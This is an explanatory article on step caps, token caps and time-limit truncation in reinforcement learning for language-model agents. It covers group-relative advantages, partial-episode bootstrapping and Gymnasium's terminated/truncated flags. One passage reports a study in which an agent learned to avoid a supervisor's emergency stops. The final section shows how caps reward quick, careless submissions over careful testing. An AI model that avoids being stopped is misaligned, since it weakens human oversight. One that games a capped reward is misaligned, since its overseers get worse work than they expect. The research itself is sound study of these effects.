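# Episode truncation and step caps in training and their effects on agent behavior

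## Episodes, rewards and the limits placed on agent training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Developers now use this method to turn language models into agents that fix bugs in code or research questions on the web. A single practice attempt can take dozens of actions and many minutes, and some attempts would never end on their own. Developers therefore set caps on steps, tokens or time, and an attempt that reaches a cap stops even if the task is unfinished.

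A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the end. The term in classical reinforcement learning is *episode*, and papers on language models often use *rollout* or *trajectory*. A run *terminates* when the task ends because the agent succeeds, fails or submits its work. A cap *truncates* a run when it stops the run before the task has ended.

### Reward, return and value

*Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018) is the field's standard textbook, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, covers the same basic vocabulary more briefly. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the world, picks an action, and gets a reward, which may be zero. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, written π. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

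The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over the run, not a high reward at any one step. This total, counted from step t onward, is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. In a task without an end, it also keeps their sum finite, but language-model runs always end and don't need this. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), found that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Most language-model runs earn a single reward at the very end, for a correct answer or a working fix. With γ = 1, a success after 100 steps counts as much as a success after ten. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 would be worth about 0.91 at the start of the ten-step run and only 0.37 at the start of the 100-step run, so a discount would by itself favour short runs. Since language-model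 training almost never applies one, any pressure towards brevity must come from something else, such as an explicit penalty on length or the cap.

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. The advantage of an action in state s is the expected return after taking that action, minus V(s). A positive advantage means that the action's expected return is higher than the policy's average from that state.

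### How reward changes the model

Policy-gradient methods adjust the model directly. The trainer samples runs from the current policy, works out whether each action did better or worse than expected, and shifts the model's parameters θ accordingly. In one formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here J(θ) is the expected return, and ∇J(θ) is the direction to move the parameters to raise it. The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes action aₜ more probable in state sₜ, and the advantage A sets the sign and size of the step in that direction. E is the average over sampled runs. The sum includes only actions the agent took, so anything it might have done after a cap stopped it contributes nothing.

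The formula needs an estimate of the advantage, and the older way to get one is to train a second network as a value function. Most language-model training now avoids this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, traces the usual replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, to the DeepSeekMath project, and gives the saving in memory as one of its attractions. GRPO samples several runs on the same task and lets the group serve as the yardstick. As *ClawGym II* (2026) writes it, the advantage of run i is

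Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the mean reward of the group, σ its standard deviation, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four runs attempt the same bug, and only the first produces a fix that passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The successful run gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If two of the four had succeeded, each success would get +1 and each failure −1. If all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

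Groups in which every run earns the same reward are common. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a coding agent with a nine-billion-parameter model and eight runs per task. In their plain GRPO baseline, every run failed in 1,076 of 2,116 groups and every run succeeded in another 164, leaving 876 groups with differences in reward to learn from.

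Variants calculate the advantage differently. Tang and colleagues subtract the group mean without dividing by σ, which gives +0.75 and −0.25 in the four-run example. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project on web-research agents that handle text and images, compares each run with the average of the *other* runs, so the success would score +1 and each failure −⅓. All of these are group-relative advantages, which measure a run's reward only relative to those of other runs on the same task.

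They also give the whole run one number and apply it to every token the model wrote, which is a crude signal for long runs. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) object in *TRACE* that a failed search may open with several good queries, and the update then penalizes those queries as much as the mistake that ruined the search. To fix this, they add a separate credit for each tool call, but the version without it remains a common baseline.

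### What a run looks like

In the coding setup of Tang and colleagues, a run begins with a prompt that includes a description of the bug. In each turn, the model reasons in text and writes a shell command, for example to search the repository for a function. The harness, the software around the model, executes the command and appends the output to the context, which the model reads before its next turn. In later turns, the model might open a file, edit it, run some tests and edit it again. To submit its work, the model issues a special command that prints a completion marker and the patch. The harness then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the task's tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

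Search agents follow the same pattern with other tools. The agent in *VSearcher* by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) answers questions about images. It repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation until it gives a final answer. Its possible actions are image search, text search and page visits. A separate language model judges the final answer, and the agent again receives a reward of 1 or 0.

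The word "step" can refer to a token or to a larger unit. In Yang and colleagues' formal treatment, each token is an action, so a response of a thousand tokens is a thousand steps. People who build agents usually count turns or tool calls instead, and a step cap limits the number of these larger units. The policy gradient is still computed token by token, using only the tokens the model generates and not the tools' output.

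### The kinds of cap

Besides step caps, there are token caps, which may limit what the model writes in a single turn or response, or the whole context, including tool results. Timeouts limit the clock time of a whole run or a single command.

Training setups usually combine several limits. *FC-SWE* (2026), on coding agents that get a second attempt after a failure, allows 100 interactions per attempt, a context of 65,536 tokens, 1,800 seconds for the agent and 120 seconds for any one command. Fifteen commands that each ran for the full 120 seconds would use up the agent's time with 85 interactions left. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), which trains a coding agent online by a different method, permits 100 turns of up to 8,192 tokens each in a context of 131,072. Sixteen turns at full length fill that context, and an agent can reach turn 100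 only if its turns, including tool output, average no more than about 1,300 tokens. So a run often hits another limit before the step cap, and a verbose agent and a terse one may hit different limits under identical settings.

### Why developers cap runs

The plainest reason is that long runs slow training and use more compute. In *Heddle*, a system for scheduling agent runs, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cite analyses in which generating runs takes over 80% of training time. Tai and colleagues collect 512 runs in each training round, which took 14.8 minutes on average with a cap of 25 tool turns. After they raised the cap to 50 and then 75, the average rose to 25.3 minutes, with a peak of 36.2. Tang and colleagues limit their agent to 60 turns and 64K tokens of context in training to save compute, but allow it 150 turns and 128K at evaluation. The agent makes a group of attempts at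 each task in training and only one at evaluation.

Slow outliers make this worse. A group-relative advantage requires the rewards of all runs in the group, so the finished runs have to wait for the slowest. In one group shown in *Pacemaker* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), seven runs finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470. The Heddle team profiled coding runs and found that the slowest took more than four times as long as the median. *Seer* (2025) reports that the slow tail takes up to nearly half of the time spent generating runs. Trainers can't simply screen out slow tasks in advance, because two runs from the same prompt can take different amounts of time. One may pass its first test, while the other fails it and goes through several rounds of repair.

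Asynchronous training can reduce this problem. In *MOLT* (2026), training continues on completed groups of runs while others are still in progress, so a slow run delays only its own group. However, some of the training data then comes from a slightly outdated version of the model, and *Seer* notes that many practitioners still prefer to wait for all runs to finish.

Memory sets a harder limit. The context grows with every turn, and according to *WAR* (2026), the memory for one long request can grow from a small amount to tens of gigabytes, forcing the system to interrupt other requests and redo their work later. During the update, a trainer that treats the whole run as one sequence must hold all of it in the graphics processors' memory at once, which *QUEST* (2026) describes as infeasible for very long runs. *QUEST* therefore splits runs into sessions for training, and it still caps them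 at 100 turns.

An agent can also get stuck in a loop, repeating a search it has already made or writing the same fallback phrase, and may never submit anything. Tai and colleagues subtract reward for both kinds of repetition. They also found that incorrect runs used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every point they plotted, and they describe long sequences of low-quality actions after an agent has lost the right direction. A cap on turns cuts these sequences short, but it also cuts off slow runs that were about to succeed, because it depends only on the number of turns.

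### How large the caps are

Step caps in reports from 2026 differ by a factor of fifty. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) allows four tool calls for questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives a coding agent up to 200 turns.

| Study | Agent's task | Caps during training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Multi-hop questions | 4 tool-call turns (step cap); 4,096 response tokens (token cap) |
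| Zhang and colleagues, *VSearcher* | Web search about images | 30 steps (step cap); 28K response tokens (token cap); 2.5 hours (timeout) |
| Tao and colleagues, *TRACE* | Search in a fixed document collection | 60 tool turns (step cap) |
| Tang and colleagues | Software repair | 60 turns (step cap); 65,536 tokens of context (token cap) |
| Tai and colleagues, *Long-MDR* | Web research with images | 25, then 50, then 75 tool turns (step cap); 128k tokens of context (token cap) |
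| *FC-SWE* | Software repair | 100 interactions (step cap); 65,536 tokens of context (token cap); 1,800 s per agent and 120 s per command (timeouts) |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Software repair | 200 turns (step cap); 256k tokens of context (token cap) |

A cap's size is hard to interpret without knowing how long the runs under it were. Zhao and colleagues allowed four tool calls, but with Qwen3-8B, their default model, the agent trained only on final answers averaged 1.7 search turns at test time. The 75-turn cap set by Tai and colleagues was looser still, since their agent made about 22 tool calls per run in the last rounds of training. By contrast, the agent that Tang and colleagues trained with plain GRPO averaged 52 turns per training run under a cap of 60, so a large share of those runs must have ended at or near the limit. These figures suggest that the 60-turn cap is the most likely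 of the three to have shaped behaviour, even though it looks generous next to the first row of the table.

Suppose the agent is cut off at turn 60 with the right diagnosis and half a patch, but has submitted nothing. If the trainer scores the run as a failure, the group comparison lowers the probability of every token in it, including the diagnosis. If the trainer leaves the run out of the update, a practice called masking, the diagnosis is not reinforced. Either way, the update doesn't distinguish an agent that was lost from one that was two turns short of a fix.

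## True endings and time-limit cutoffs in classical reinforcement learning

People training simulated robots and game-playing programs had to handle unfinished runs years before anyone trained language models to fix bugs. A simulated robot that has learned to walk can keep walking indefinitely, so its trainers stop it after perhaps 1,000 steps and restart it somewhere else. The learning algorithm must then assign a value to the state where the run stopped. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the right value depends on why the limit exists, and that common practice gets it wrong.

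They distinguish two cases. Sometimes the limit belongs to the task, as when a robot has to travel as far as it can in a fixed time. Nothing after the deadline counts, and the quantity to maximize is the return up to the last step, T:

G(t:T) = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T

In other cases the limit exists only in training. For example, developers may want a robot that can walk for as long as needed, but cut practice runs short because frequent restarts expose it to more varied situations. The agent should then maximize the full return Gₜ, including the rewards it would have collected after the cutoff. The coding agent that Tang and colleagues trained with 60 turns and evaluated with 150 is closer to this case, since the shorter cap was meant to save compute.

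### When the limit belongs to the task

If a time limit is part of the task, the state must include the time left. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next, an assumption called the Markov property. A robot in a given pose with 100 steps left has a different future from a robot in the same pose with one step left, so the pose alone is not a full state. Pardo and colleagues describe such a task as a stack of T copies of the same world, one for each time step. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and the last copy leads to an end state that gives no reward. An agent that observes only the pose can't distinguish states that differ only in the time left, which is a form of *state aliasing*.

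To an agent that can't observe the time, a time limit looks like random termination. The apparent probability of termination in a given state depends on the agent's own behaviour. With a limit of T steps, an agent that stays in its starting state for the whole run will find that one in T of its steps there ends the run, but if it always leaves at once, no run will end there. The same state therefore seems to become more or less dangerous as the policy changes during training.

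The remedy is *time-awareness*, which means giving the agent the remaining time as part of its observation. The value function then takes two inputs, the state and the time left, v(s, T − t). After each step, the learner moves its estimate towards a target y:

y = r, if the run ended for any reason, including the time limit

y = r + γ v̂(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and v̂ is the learner's current estimate of the value. Using this estimate to complete the target is called *bootstrapping*. An agent without a clock follows the same rule, but its value estimate can't take the remaining time as an input. If it reaches a state sometimes at the limit and sometimes earlier, the target is r on some visits and r + γ v̂(s′) on others, and the estimate drifts to an average that is wrong for both. If the limit never varies, the elapsed time works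 as well as the remaining time, and the agent can track it by counting its own steps.

The smallest example in the paper is the Last Moment problem, which has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The run ends after T steps. The best plan is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, and a time-aware agent can learn it. An agent that observes only "A" has to follow the same policy at every step in A. With T = 3, jumping at once returns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Jumping with some fixed probability at each step doesn't help either, because a jump on the first step, which returns −1, is at least as likely as a jump on the third, which returns 1. This agent does best by never jumping, for a return of 0.

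The Queue of Cars problem shows why an agent that faces risk benefits from knowing how many steps remain. A car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. On each step the agent can stay in the queue, which moves the car forward one slot with a probability of 50%, or overtake, which moves it forward with a probability of 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the run. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting. With ten steps left in the same slot, waiting is better because it succeeds 99.9% of the time, while an agent that starts by overtaking can succeed at most 90% of the time.

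Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm with a learned value function. The time-aware agent learned to choose between the two actions based on the distance and the time left. Each agent without a clock learned a fixed choice between the safe and dangerous moves at each position, and these choices varied with the random seed. Taking more risk as the deadline approaches is correct in this problem, so riskier behaviour near a limit is not in itself a sign that training has gone wrong.

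They also added the remaining time, scaled to between −1 and 1, to the observations in 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary agent often kept pace with the time-aware one at first and then stalled, for instance on the two-legged Walker2d and the Humanoid. The researchers attribute this to the agents' improvement, because a clumsy robot falls long before the limit and only a competent one reaches the cutoff often enough for it to distort the value estimates.

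With a discount factor (γ) of 1, the ordinary agent often diverged. To see why the discount matters, suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 100 with 1,000 steps left and about 99 with 500 left, so confusing the two does little harm. With γ = 1, the returns are 1,000 and 500. Language-model training almost always sets γ to 1, so it lacks the protection of discounting, although a model's context contains its earlier turns and gives it some idea of how many it has used.

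In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped normally and then threw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining extra distance in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The agent that wasn't told how much time remained never learned to dive. When the researchers set γ to 1, that agent stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright.

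Control theorists had long planned backwards from deadlines and knew that the best action depends on the time left. In reinforcement learning, Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) made the same point, with an algorithm that could learn about several remaining times at once. Learning about them together works only if rewards and the effects of actions don't change over time, an assumption that Pardo's group drops.

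### When the limit exists only in training

A robot that dives at step 300 is no use to someone who wants it to keep moving. If the limit exists only in training, the agent should act as if the run would continue, and the learner has to count the rewards that would have followed. It can't observe them, but it does have an estimate of their total, which is the value of the last state reached. The value of any earlier state is then the reward collected up to the cutoff plus the discounted value of the state at the cutoff:

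v(s) = E[ G(t:T) + γᵀ⁻ᵗ v(S_T) ]

Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. In the one-step update, it gives the following target:

y = r, if the task itself ended

y = r + γ v̂(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit

The table compares the rules. An "ordinary" agent is one that has no clock and treats a cutoff as a true ending.

| What just happened | Ordinary agent | Time-aware agent | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
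|---|---|---|---|
| The task ended, for example in a fall or at the goal | r | r | r |
| The run hit the limit with the task still open | r | r | r + γ v̂(s′) |
| The run continues | r + γ v̂(s′) | r + γ v̂(s′, T − t − 1) | r + γ v̂(s′) |

The ordinary agent and the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping differ only in the target they use at a cutoff, but this can greatly change the value estimates. In a task that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, with γ = 0.99, every state has a value of 100. At a cutoff, the ordinary target is 1 and the correct one is 100. If all the states look alike and one step in T is a cutoff, the ordinary estimate settles where v = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)v. That is about 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps, 75 for 300 and 34 for 50, so the error grows quickly as the limit gets shorter.

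The direction of the error depends on the rewards still to come. If they are positive, as in walking tasks, a cutoff makes a good state look worse than it is. If each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches a goal, a cutoff removes the remaining penalties, so a state far from the goal looks better than it is.

White's *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a forerunner of partial-episode bootstrapping, treated a series of episodes as one continuing task whose discount factor changes where one episode joins the next. Partial-episode bootstrapping instead keeps the discount constant, and the agent never experiences a jump from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. It also works for any interruption from outside the task, not only time limits.

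### One gridworld, three policies

The Two-Goal Gridworld is a small environment that shows how the three rules differ. It has a goal worth 50 in its top-right corner and another worth 20 in its bottom-left corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying in place gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. A run starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained each agent with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every cell, so errors can't come from a neural network's approximations.

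For the ordinary agent, the cell next to the large goal comes to be worth 50 − 1 = 49, and the one next to the small goal 19. An agent in any other cell may have one, two or three steps left. In two of these three cases the run continues after a move, and the update bootstraps from the next cell. In the third, the limit ends the run, and the target is just the cost of the move. The estimate therefore settles at:

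v(s) = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 · max v(s′)) + ⅓(−1)

where the maximum is over the neighbouring cells. Starting from 49, the formula gives about 31.3 for a cell two moves from the large goal, 19.7 at three moves and 12.0 at four. But no run lasts four steps, so an agent that starts four moves away can't reach the goal at all.

| Moves from the large goal | Ordinary agent's estimate | Average return from walking towards the goal, with one, two or three steps left | Estimate with partial-episode bootstrapping |
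|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | −2.0 | 44.6 |

The third column follows from the rules of the game if the three remaining times are equally common, as the formula assumes. From four moves away, walking towards the goal loses about 2 on average, yet the ordinary agent estimates its value at +12. This happens because the agent bases each cell's value on that of the next cell closer to the goal. Each of these updates comes from a run that had time for one more step, but no single run has time for all four moves.

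The ordinary agent therefore always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there. The time-aware agent heads for the nearest goal if it has enough time and otherwise stays put, which carries no penalty. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent heads for the large goal from anywhere. This is the right policy if runs have no limit outside training, because even ten moves away the large goal is worth about 36, well above the 19 available beside the small one. The ordinary agent solves neither problem, because the value it assigns to distant goals is too high for the three-step task and too low for the unlimited one.

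An agent doesn't need a clock to act well in the three-step version. Every run starts with three steps, so it could walk if a goal is within three moves and stay put otherwise. The error comes from bootstrapping during training across runs with different amounts of time left. Monte Carlo methods avoid this error because they learn from the complete return of each run and don't bootstrap, so their estimates would look like the third column. They still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock, because it requires different actions in states that look the same to the agent. They also ignore rewards after the cutoff, as the ordinary agent does, so they don't recover the unlimited policy.

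Group-relative training of language models is a Monte Carlo method in this sense, because it scores each run by its actual reward. It therefore avoids the leak, but it has no v̂ for estimating the rest of the return when a run hits the cap.

### Short practice runs and long tests

The second case raises the question of whether an agent trained only in short runs can perform well in long ones. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d in runs of 300 steps and tested them in runs of up to a million. The agents with partial-episode bootstrapping did significantly better than those with ordinary PPO. The researchers also report that a Hopper agent trained only in runs of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

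"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" also tests a task with no natural end, the Infinite Cube Pusher, in which the agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the cube arrives, and the target then moves to a new random place. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test runs lasted 1,000. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the ordinary agent. The ordinary update assigns zero value to the position at the cutoff, so the agent gets no credit for progress towards a target it would have reached a few steps later.

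In these experiments, whether a short training limit confined the agent to short-run behaviour depended on what the update did at the cutoff.

The same correction also solved a puzzle about replay buffers, which many algorithms use to store past steps and learn from random samples of them. Zhang and Sutton showed in 2017 that a large buffer can badly hurt learning. One of their examples was a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result over 30 random seeds, then changed only the treatment of the cutoff. Learning became much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference. They argue that the states where runs time out change as the agent improves. A large buffer still contains cutoffs from early training, when the agent wandered, and an ordinary learner keeps treating those states as endings.

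Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on v̂ being reliable at the cutoff. If the agent has rarely been beyond that point, the estimate there is a guess, and the update passes the guess back to earlier states. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting runs from widely varied states, so that some begin where others end. This is easy for a hopping robot, whose millionth step looks much like its hundredth. It is harder for a coding agent, which at turn 150 may have a long history of edits behind it and be in a situation that no 60-turn training run ever reached.

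They also explain why agents without a clock often do well enough. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or the observations may contain clues about the time, such as the distance travelled. The agent may seldom meet the same state at different times, or it may discount future rewards so heavily that confusion about the time has little effect. An agent with a memory of past observations can also make up for some of the missing information, although supplying the time directly is simpler.

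### One flag for two endings

OpenAI's Gym, released in 2016 and for years the most popular software in the field, made it easy to mistake a time-limit cutoff for a true ending. Gym gave researchers a common interface to simulated tasks. After each action, its `step` function returned an observation, a reward, a flag named `done` and a dictionary of extra information. `done` was true when the run was over, whether because a simulated robot had fallen or because the time limit had expired. The dictionary contained the reason, under the key `TimeLimit.truncated`, but many programmers never checked it.

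The documentation page Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows the resulting error in one line of code. The usual target was

reward + gamma × (1 − done) × value of next state

which removes the value of the next state at every ending. The correct version differs by one word:

reward + gamma × (1 − terminated) × value of next state

The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, explains the history in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. In July 2022, its developers looked at the four tutorials that Google ranked highest for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known variant of Q-learning that uses neural networks). Only the one from TensorFlow Agents treated the two endings correctly. Google had noticed the flaw in Gym and written its own interface, in which `step` returns a discount factor instead of `done`.

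From version 0.26, Gym replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and Gymnasium kept them. The developers had considered less disruptive changes, such as a special type of `done` that also carried the reason for the ending, but rejected them because old code would have kept running without an error, giving nobody a reason to correct it. They rejected Google's solution partly for the same reason and partly because it relied on a discount factor, which belongs to the learning method and not to the task.

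According to Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*, Gymnasium's truncation flag comes only from the time-limit wrapper, a small piece of code around the environment, unless the environment defines its own truncation. Gymnasium therefore treats a time limit as outside the task by default. The developer has to decide whether the deadline is actually part of the task. If it is, the developer has to report it as a termination and include the time in the agent's observations, for which Gymnasium supplies a second wrapper.

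*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, because the episode ends first, as in Hopper's photo finish. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but loses some time on the last lap. The designer chooses between these driving styles by setting one flag.

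Libraries of learning algorithms were slow to adopt the distinction. Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2022) shows that the library added proper timeout handling in July 2021 for algorithms that reuse stored experience and in January 2022 for PPO and its relatives, more than three years after the paper. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast GPU code, sets the value after a termination to zero and requires the caller to supply the value after a truncation.

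### What the mistake costs

The measured effects of distinguishing true endings from time-limit cutoffs vary, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once and restarted each one after a fall or after 20 seconds. The value network could learn to predict falls but not timeouts, because its input didn't include the elapsed time. Bootstrapping at the timeouts greatly reduced the network's prediction error and raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground. Robots trained without it still learned to walk, but less well.

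*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains with a different algorithm, TD3, which learns from stored experience. The gains were largest for the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the other robots.

The main opposing evidence comes from *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* by Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020). They trained more than 250,000 agents on five control tasks to compare over 50 design choices, and how they handled time limits made no visible difference. They suggest that the limit of 1,000 steps was too long for the handling to matter, and advise that large limits need no special treatment.

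The length of the limit can't be the whole explanation. The walking robots took 50 actions per second, so their 20-second runs also lasted 1,000 steps, and *Learning to Locomote* used the same limit. The scoring may have played a part, because Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, including the early period when most robots fall long before the limit. That doesn't account for HalfCheetah, which has no fall condition and always runs until the limit, so the choice of algorithm probably matters too. Pardo's group found some of its clearest differences when the agent had to continue far beyond the length of its training runs, but none of these three studies reports that test.

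Handling timeouts correctly can appear to make performance worse. In Weights & Biases' *MountainCar v0 Regression Investigation*, a developer traced a drop in DQN's performance on a simple driving task to the code that handled timeouts, and switching that code off restored it. This was a single test with one set of hyperparameters, the algorithm's adjustable settings, which were probably suited to the earlier, incorrect handling.

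The length of a time limit also affects results, separately from how the update treats the cutoff. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three good versions differed significantly on nine of the games. One of the three allowed longer episodes by default, and when the researchers lowered its limit to the 108,000 frames used by the others, the differences disappeared on three of the nine. That version's average score fell from about 2.1 million to 850,000 on Atlantis but rose from −13.4 to −3.0 on Double Dunk. Part of the fall on Atlantis may reflect less time to score points, since the researchers measured scores in the training episodes, which had the shorter limit.

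In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show that the label alone can change behaviour. They study agents that learn from a supervisor with an emergency stop. In one test, they started from an existing policy for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, and attached no reward or penalty to the stops, so further training should have left the policy as it was. But they marked each stop as a termination, and the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else. Its rate of successful landings collapsed. Because a termination has no value after it, each stop acted as a penalty nobody had specified, and this outweighed the influence of the original policy. For their main experiments, they mark the stops as truncations, which adds γV(s′) back to the target.

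The supervisor's stop differs from a plain timer because the lander could avoid it by flying differently, whereas Hopper cannot postpone its cutoff at step 300.

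## Why a cap can teach an agent to finish early

Group-relative training has no estimate of what an agent might have achieved after a cutoff, and trainers commonly give zero to a run that reaches its cap unfinished. Let T be the number of steps an agent takes to submit a correct result, with T infinite if it never submits one. If success earns 1, everything else earns 0 and γ is 1, then the expected return under a cap of K steps is

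J(π) = P(T ≤ K)

Training therefore raises the agent's chance of succeeding *within K steps*, which can differ from its chance of succeeding at all. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the objective for tool-using agents as a success rate that depends on K.

Computer scientists had already met this problem with search algorithms whose running times are random. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013) argues that under a time limit the right measure is the probability of finding a solution before the limit, and that the average running time is almost uninformative. It compares two algorithms on one problem, one that started fast but levelled off at a success rate of about 9%, and another that started slowly and kept improving. Their curves crossed at about 120 steps, so which algorithm looked better depended only on the cutoff. Unlike these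 algorithms, which never returned a wrong solution, a language-model agent can submit a wrong patch, which makes a fast and careless strategy possible.

### A quick strategy and a careful one

Suppose a coding agent has two ways of handling a bug. The quick strategy edits the line most likely to contain the bug, always submits at step 8, and is right 40% of the time. The careful strategy reproduces the bug and runs the tests first. It is right in 80% of the runs it finishes, but only 30% of runs finish within 10 steps, while 95% finish within 30. For simplicity, assume its accuracy is the same in short and long runs.

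| Cap | Quick strategy's score | Careful strategy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.40 | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 |
| 30 steps | 0.40 | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 |

The careful strategy is twice as accurate but scores lower under the shorter cap. The ranking changes at the cap where the careful strategy finishes half of its runs, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Suppose a trainer samples eight runs, four of each strategy, with a cap of 10. Two quick runs and one careful run are right, and the cap cuts off the other three careful runs. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so without scaling each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure has −0.375.

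| Strategy | Successes | Failures | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 × (+0.625) | 2 × (−0.375) | +0.5 |
| Careful | 1 × (+0.625) | 3 × (−0.375) | −0.5 |

Runs of the same strategy share their early decisions, such as whether to reproduce the bug before editing, so their advantages add up on those decisions. The update therefore makes the quick strategy more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.48 roughly doubles both sums but doesn't change their signs. With a cap of 30, a typical group would have two successes from the quick runs and three from the careful ones, and the sums would become −0.5 for the quick runs and +0.5 for the careful ones. These sums count the cut-off runs as failures, and would change if those runs were masked.

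More generally, if the agent picks the quick strategy with probability p, the average push towards it (measured on the log-odds of that choice) is

p(1 − p) × (quick score − careful score)

With a cap of 10, the second factor is 0.16 for every value of p, so the push is always in the same direction, though it weakens as careful runs become rare. At p = 0.95, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no careful run. If the trainer then raised the cap to 30, most groups would provide no comparison between the strategies, so the careful one would return slowly.

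The reward rule implies that a cap can push agents to finish early, but only experiments can show how much it changes real agents' behavior.

An agent can also score well under a cap by doing the careful work faster. If it learned to finish 60% of its careful runs within 10 steps at the same accuracy, that strategy would score 0.48 and beat the quick one. So shorter runs aren't in themselves a sign of harm. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve three maths problems in a single response of at most 8,000 tokens. In their larger model, the average response shrank from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens over 1,000 training steps, while the reward for accuracy rose from 0.142 to 0.509. Tested on one problem at a time, both models were slightly more accurate on average than before training and used over 20% fewer tokens. But the researchers compared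 accuracy only with the starting models, so it's unclear whether training with a longer cap would have produced better ones.

The capped score doesn't distinguish useful brevity from carelessness. Repeating a failed search and running the tests each use one step, and training favours dropping either if that raises the success rate within the cap. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, give a theoretical reason to expect some of the damage to appear on tasks outside training. They model longer reasoning as applying the same function more times before answering. In their toy problems, several solutions fit the training data perfectly, including shortcuts that fail on other data, and more repetitions can steer training away from the shortcuts. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems may therefore keep rising after accuracy on familiar ones levels off. Their argument doesn't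 involve scoring unfinished runs as zero, so it supports the worry about short caps only indirectly.

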